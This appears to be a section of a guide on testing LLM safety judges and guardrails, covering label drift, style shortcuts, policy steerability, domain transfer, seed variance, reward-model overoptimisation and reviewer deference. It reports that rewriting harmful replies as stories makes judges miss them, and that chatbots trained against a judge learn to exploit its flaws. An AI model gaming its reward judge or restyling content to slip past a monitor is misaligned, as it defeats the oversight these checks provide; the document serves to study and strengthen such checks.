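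Rates this low are hard to measure. Even with 10,000 labelled replies from each year, the margin of error on that 0.4-point difference would be almost as large as the difference. Two checks that need fewer new labels can help show whether the experts' standards or the traffic changed. The experts can relabel a few hundred stored boundary cases, where a shift in standards should appear first. Some labels will change through carelessness alone, so the developer needs to know how often the experts contradict themselves over a week or two. The developer can also run the same judge, with the same policy, memory and threshold, on samples from both years. If it flags more replies from this year, the traffic has changed. Otherwise, the traffic may still have changed in a way the judge can't detect.

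If the standard has changed, the policy's owner should decide whether to accept the new one. If she accepts it, the developer updates the policy and reference labels before changing the judge. If she rejects it, the experts need retraining.

If the traffic has changed, the old labels are still right, but the threshold may need to change. When violations become twice as common and nothing else changes, the odds that a reply with a given score is a violation roughly double. A reply that the judge scores at 0.1 then has about an 18% chance of being dismissive, so a developer who wants to flag everything above 10% has to lower the threshold to about 0.05. For new kinds of conversation, the developer also needs fresh labels to check whether the judge's scores still rank the replies correctly.

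## Failures that agreement with human labels does not reveal

A judge can match the experts' labels on its evaluation set without learning the criterion. Suppose 90% of the acceptable replies in the set ask the user a question, and 90% of the dismissive ones don't. A judge that only looked for question marks would be right on 90% of cases. It would also pass the dismissive reply "Did you even open the textbook?", and the developer couldn't tell from its score that it had this flaw.

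*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), a paper on medical imaging, calls this problem "underspecification", meaning that models trained to similar accuracy on one dataset can behave very differently on another. Adding more cases of the same kind doesn't help, because the shortcut works on those too. The developer has to change the cases, or retrain the judge, and check whether the verdicts change only when they should.

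### Reliance on style

Judges learn to rely on style because it often predicts the label in their training data. Lim and colleagues argue that judges trained on one fixed policy tend to memorise polite wording, refusal phrases and apologies. The hypothetical judge that approved any reply containing "your feelings are valid" relied on wording in the same way.

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges' verdicts changed when replies were rewritten in a different style with the same content. They took 100 replies from JailbreakBench, a public dataset for comparing judges. A majority of three people had labelled half of the replies harmful. A language model then rewrote each reply as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. New human labels for the rewrites, made without access to the original labels, matched the originals almost perfectly, so a good judge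 should have given nearly the same verdicts. The table shows the share of harmful replies each judge missed and the share of harmless ones it wrongly flagged.

| Judge | Missed: original | Missed: bullets | Missed: news | Missed: story | False alarms: original | False alarms: story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's judge | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
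| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

HarmBench's judge had the largest change, missing 6 of the 50 harmful replies in their original form and 18 when they read like stories. WildGuard's miss rate rose by 10 points, which is only five replies. The three judges that missed more harmful stories also raised fewer false alarms, so the story style made them more lenient overall. A lower threshold for stories might recover some of the misses, but HarmBench's judge made 12 new errors and corrected only 4. All four judges date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. People who set out to fool a judge can cause far more misses than an accidental change of style.

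A developer can run the same test on the dismissive-reply judge in a day, but this criterion is partly about style. If a language model turns a warm reply to the student into five bullet points, the new version may be dismissive. People therefore have to relabel every rewritten reply, and the developer should count a changed verdict as an error only where the human label stayed the same. Adding the rewritten replies to the training data should make the judge less dependent on those styles, but it won't protect against styles the developer didn't think of.

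A judge's verdicts can also depend on the style of the policy. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that adding irrelevant details to policies, such as version numbers and notes about a review committee, changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Most of these changes were from safe to unsafe. The models may have associated the official-looking details with strict policies.

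### Ignoring a change in the policy

Judges can also react too little to the policy. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 models, three of them specialised safety judges, different definitions of what counts as unsafe. They measured "steerability", the share of cases on which the verdict changes when the definition does:

steerability = (1/N) × number of cases where verdict under new policy ≠ verdict under old policy

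The models appear to have mostly kept to the standard they learned in training, whatever the prompt said. They did use new facts, however. On 194 prompts containing slang or events from after July 2024, a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised F1 by 0.06 on average, and irrelevant explanations did no noticeable harm. So a judge may correctly interpret everything in its prompt and still not apply the policy.

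Agreement with human labels won't reveal that a judge is applying its own standard instead of the policy it was given if the two are similar. The developer should measure how often the verdict flips when the policy changes, separating cases where the right verdict changes, such as the crisis-line reply, from cases where only the policy's wording changes. The flip rate should be 100% in the first group and zero in the second. Training on contradictory policies should help the judge change its verdict when it needs to, but each new policy needs its own check, because a judge may follow an unusual rule about drug sales and ignore one about tone.

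### Weak transfer to new domains

An evaluation set usually comes from the same service as the training data, so it doesn't show how well the judge would work on other services. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared 19 guardrail models across eight domains. They extracted over 1,000 rules from more than 150 real policies, such as platform rules and professional codes. Language models then wrote more than 100,000 examples, pairing violations with acceptable texts on the same topics. The table gives F1 for five of the guardrails.

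| Domain | Granite Guardian (3B) | WildGuard | Llama Guard 4 | Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Llama Guard 3 (1B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media (messaging) | 71.1% | 76.0% | 62.1% | 61.2% | 46.7% |
| EU AI Act | 67.9% | 56.6% | 5.3% | 37.0% | 50.4% |
| Human resources (service companies) | 80.1% | 77.0% | 36.3% | 27.4% | 48.2% |
| Finance | 90.4% | 86.5% | 58.5% | 49.6% | 46.9% |
| Law | 80.2% | 76.4% | 56.6% | 44.2% | 48.1% |
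| Education | 80.0% | 69.4% | 33.5% | 28.6% | 46.0% |
| Code generation | 63.8% | 55.0% | 39.0% | 13.8% | 50.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 85.0% | 80.2% | 83.5% | 81.6% | 51.8% |

A developer who tested only on cybersecurity would think the first four models were about equally good, but on education the best and worst of those four differ by 51 points.

The 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 appears to have flagged examples at random in Kang and colleagues' evaluation, even though its average F1 was higher than the 8-billion-parameter version's. About half of the examples are violations, so a model that flagged half of them at random would have an F1 of 50%, and the small model scored between 46% and 52% in every domain. It beat the larger model on average because the larger one flagged very little in several domains. Kang and colleagues also conclude, partly from this comparison, that larger models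 aren't always better. A judge that flagged everything would have an F1 of 67%, which is higher than any of the 19 guardrails scored on code generation.

Some of the low scores probably reflect differences in policy. A guardrail with no category for insider trading needs that category added, whereas a judge that has the category but misses insider trading when it is described in banking terms needs more examples.

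Before release, the developer can test whether the judge works on new subjects by leaving one subject out of the training data. For the dismissive-reply judge, that might mean training on everything except conversations about bereavement, then testing on those. If recall drops sharply, the judge will probably also miss dismissive replies on other subjects absent from its training data. Labelling a few hundred replies on a new subject usually fixes the problem for that subject only.

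It can also make the judge worse at subjects it used to handle well. The average F1 of the Llama Guard series on rules from Instagram rose from 0.29 in the first version to 0.61 in the fourth, with the largest gains on categories such as misinformation. But F1 on hate speech fell from 0.78 in the third version to 0.73 in the fourth. The developer should keep every old subject in the evaluation set and report a score for each.

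### A small scorer that did transfer

Training in one domain sometimes carries over to another. In 2026, a researcher fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to score insecure code 100 and secure code 0, then used it on ordinary advice, such as answers to whether deli meat is safe to eat during pregnancy if it looks fresh.

The answers came from two versions of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. The researcher had fine-tuned one on 5,000 examples of insecure code, which can also worsen a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, and the other on 5,000 examples of secure code. The scorer gave the first version's answers higher scores, and the difference was small but statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model, couldn't tell the two versions apart when given the same answers. Neither could the small Gemma model without its training on code, so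 the scorer must have learned something from the code that also applied to advice.

It isn't clear what the scorer learned. All the code came from one collection, and the scorer belonged to the same model family as the models it scored, so it may have recognised traces of that collection instead of bad advice. Even in its own domain, it didn't flag code that runs arbitrary text as a command, because no training example contained that flaw. When the researcher added medical examples to the training data, the scorer got worse at judging everyday advice.

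The experiment's most useful feature is its comparison model. An earlier scorer seemed to detect bad behaviour very well, but it flagged any fine-tuned model, including one trained on harmless examples. If the dismissive-reply judge gives higher scores to a new version of the chatbot, a developer can check for the same problem by having the judge score a version with a harmless change, such as a different greeting. If those scores also rise, the judge is probably reacting to the change in style.

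### Different verdicts from equally accurate judges

A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples and the starting weights of any new layer. Two judges trained with different seeds can be equally accurate and still disagree about individual replies. If each is wrong on 100 of the same 1,000 replies and they share 60 of those errors, they will give different verdicts on 80 replies.

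Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, measured this by fine-tuning one toxicity classifier 40 times, changing only the seed. They kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as a published model and ran them on four public datasets. They used two measures. "Arbitrariness" is the share of texts on which any two of the models disagree. Pairwise disagreement is the share of pairs of models that disagree, averaged over all n texts:

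disagreement = (1/n) × Σ 2k(M − k) / (M(M − 1))

Here M is the number of models and k is the number that flag a particular text. If 5 of 35 models flag it, 25% of model pairs disagree.

Arbitrariness was 34.2% and pairwise disagreement was 8.3%. For a second classifier, with 16 versions, the figures were 23.9% and 6.9%. The models disagreed more on texts that had divided human annotators, but they also disagreed on some texts where the annotators were unanimous.

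Gomez and colleagues compare the results to a judge who flips a coin in 34% of court cases, which overstates the problem. A text counts as arbitrary if even one of the 35 models disagrees with the rest, so adding models can only raise the rate. On a typical disputed text, about 5 of the 35 disagreed with the rest. The 8.3% figure is more relevant to a developer who plans to release one judge, because it estimates how many verdicts would change if the developer retrained with another seed. The datasets were also deliberately difficult. The published model was right on only 58% to 83% of their texts, and ordinary chatbot traffic should produce less disagreement.

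Later work found the same pattern on other tasks. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model from 2019, with five random seeds on each of 13 standard language tasks.

| Task | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between seeds | Answers that differ between two seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 94.5% | 0.16 points | 3% |
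| Do these questions mean the same? (QQP) | 92.0% | 0.07 points | 4% |
| Yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 85.1% | 0.24 points | 5% |
| Is this word used in the same sense? (WiC) | 68.4% | 2.83 points | 21% |

On the first three tasks, accuracy was so stable that a developer would have no reason to suspect the answers differed. Answers tended to be more consistent on tasks with more training data, but the relationship was only moderate.

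Fixing the seed makes a judge easier to reproduce but doesn't make its verdicts less arbitrary, and it may not even make training repeatable. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) describes models trained with the same seed and data order. Small differences in hardware rounding still changed how often the models admitted that an attempt had failed, while their accuracy stayed about the same. Those models weren't judges, but a judge's training depends on the same kind of arithmetic.

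The developer can test whether verdicts depend on the random seed by training five judges with different seeds and comparing their verdicts on a few thousand unlabelled replies. If the judges often disagree, the developer can use the majority verdict and send close votes to a person. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that groups of medical models became more accurate and more stable when they could decline to answer on close votes. It also found that models with more capacity disagreed less, which puts small judges at a disadvantage.

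Running five guardrails would normally take five times as much compute as running one. With frozen features, the large model runs only once and five small classifiers share its output. The classifiers will all miss distinctions that this output doesn't capture, and they will all learn any errors in the labels. Voting among them can't correct these failures.

### Training a chatbot to please the judge

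Developers often use a judge's scores to improve the chatbot as well as to check it. The simplest method is best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n replies and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the developer trains the chatbot to produce replies that score well. Both methods favour good replies, but also replies that the judge overrates.

Suppose the dismissive-reply judge gives its best scores to any reply that contains "your feelings are valid", and 10% of the chatbot's drafts contain the phrase. If the judge is used to choose among 16 drafts, the chance that at least one contains the phrase is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, so the share of users who receive it rises from 10% to 81%. The judge's accuracy on its old evaluation set doesn't change, because that set contains the old mixture of replies. A guardrail that makes the chatbot retry until a draft passes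 has a similar but milder effect.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far this can go. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters define the "gold" score. They used its preferences to train smaller judges, called proxies, and then optimised a chatbot against the proxies. They described the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the chatbot's replies before and after. For best-of-n, this divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score followed these formulas:

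best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

The constant α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β how fast the proxy's errors offset that improvement. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α / (2β) and then falls. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the score is 0.90 for the best of 16 replies, 1.00 for the best of about 150 and 0.66 for the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to experiments with up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. That makes the formula more convincing than if it had only been fitted to existing data.

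Random error in the proxy can't fully explain the fall. If the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, then

expected gain in quality = gain in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, half of every gain in score is a real gain in quality, so quality would rise more slowly than the score but would never fall. Quality would fall only if there were another cause, such as errors that grow as the chatbot moves towards replies unlike any in the judge's training data.

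Larger proxies and more preference data both delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Penalizing the chatbot for moving too far from its original version had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) showed that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a chatbot directly on preferences, without a separate judge. Correcting for a preference for long replies didn't stop the decline.

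Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the quality of possible replies follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M is the number of comparisons, K is the permitted divergence from the original chatbot, and p is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. They prove that

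gain in quality ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The data can identify good replies only among those that someone compared, and the best reply in a large random sample improves very slowly as the sample grows. If p is 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by only 38%. Once K exceeds the logarithm, allowing more optimisation can't improve the result and may make it worse.

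They tested this with judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, close to the size of many guardrail models, and up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The predicted pattern, in which gains grow with the square root of the logarithm of M, explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The result is a good reason to doubt that more labels alone will make a judge safe to optimise against. Developers can't use it to work out exactly when to stop, because p is hard to measure for a real chatbot. Both studies also used a model as the gold standard, and people's satisfaction might start to fall earlier or later than a reward model's scores would.

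For the dismissive-reply judge, people should therefore label a random sample of replies at several points during the chatbot's training, without seeing the judge's scores. If the judge's scores keep rising after people's ratings level off, the developer should go back to the version people rated highest. The developer can then label some of the newer replies and retrain the judge on them. This removes the errors the chatbot has already exploited, but with further training it will tend to exploit others. The developer also shouldn't use the judge that supplied the training scores to decide whether the chatbot has improved.

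### When related models write, label and grade

Language models can write the test cases, label them and grade the results. If the models all misapply the criterion in the same way, the error will go unnoticed at every stage. For example, a model asked for dismissive replies might write only rude ones. A related model would correctly label these as dismissive, and so would a judge trained on similar text. The judge could score 98% on this test even if neither its training data nor the test included a reply that politely ignores a hint of suicide.

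The tests by Fatehkia and colleagues and by Ant Group carry this risk because models supplied the labels. So does *POLY-GUARD*, where language models wrote the examples and GPT-4o helped turn the policies into rules and risk categories. One of the 19 guardrails in the comparison also runs on GPT-4o. It had the highest F1 in all three parts of the social-media domain but didn't lead in any other domain. There is no clear sign that it benefited, though the design can't rule that out.

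*MUSE* (2026) describes a platform for testing the safety of AI models. It compares the verdicts of the platform's judge, GPT-5.2, with those of WildGuard, which is based on a model from a different company. The two agreed on 98.3% of 1,175 single exchanges. But violations were so rare that chance alone would have produced about 95% agreement, and kappa was only 0.65. On 290 exchanges from longer conversations, agreement fell to 62.1% and kappa to 0.28.

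Much of the disagreement on the longer conversations was about how much compliance makes a reply unsafe. The earlier figures counted a reply as unsafe only if GPT-5.2 classified it as fully complying with a harmful request. When partial compliance also counted, kappa rose to 0.53. WildGuard was not a reliable check, since its kappa with human labels on 140 of these exchanges was only 0.44. A second model can reveal that two standards differ, but people still have to judge which is closer to what the developer wanted.

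Models from different families seem to make different mistakes when the policy's wording changes. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, two models changed their verdicts on sets of cases that hardly overlapped. A second judge from another family would therefore catch many of these errors, but it would be less useful against a misconception that both models learned from similar training text.

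The developer can check whether a test is circular by replacing one model at a time with people. Suppose the dismissive-reply judge scores 97% on replies that a model wrote and labelled. If it scores 95% after people relabel the same replies, the labels were mostly sound. If it then scores 78% on real replies that people labelled, the model-written replies were too easy or too unlike real ones. The developer can still use generated replies for training and for rare situations, but should report the judge's scores on them separately. Even real replies with human labels aren't fully independent if a related model chose which replies people saw.

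### When reviewers see the model's verdict first

Human labels aren't an independent check on a judge if reviewers see the judge's answer before giving their own. A reviewer who sees "acceptable, 94% confidence" above a reply may look for reasons to agree, especially when tired. The label then goes into the evaluation set as a human judgement and can inflate the judge's measured agreement with people.

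A model's suggestions have the most room to influence human labels in boundary cases. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested models on the moderation policy of Bluesky, a social network. When two models disagreed about a post, people chose the better decision. Agreement among these people was low, with a kappa of 0.27 on the decisions and 0.25 on which model had cited the more suitable part of the policy. The study didn't measure the influence of suggestions, but it shows how much people can disagree on the cases that developers send to reviewers. In such cases, a model's confident explanation could easily change a reviewer's decision.

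Eiras and colleagues avoided the problem by collecting new labels without showing people the original ones. A developer can measure it by randomly assigning reviewers to see the judge's verdict or not. If reviewers agree with the judge on 62% of boundary cases when they can't see its verdict and on 80% when they can, the verdict has changed about 18 answers in every 100. Some of those changes may be improvements, since a model can point out a sentence that the reviewer missed. To separate improvement from deference, the developer can show some reviewers a verdict that experts have already rejected. If these reviewers give that verdict more often than reviewers who weren't shown one, they are deferring to the model.

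Reviewers can label an example before seeing the judge's verdict, as experts should for the evaluation set, and then revise their label after seeing it. Keeping both labels shows how often the verdict changes their answer, but the developer should use only the first to measure the judge's accuracy. This takes longer, and reviewers who have read thousands of the judge's explanations may still apply its standard before they see its verdict. A few reviewers who have never worked with the judge should therefore label a sample from time to time.
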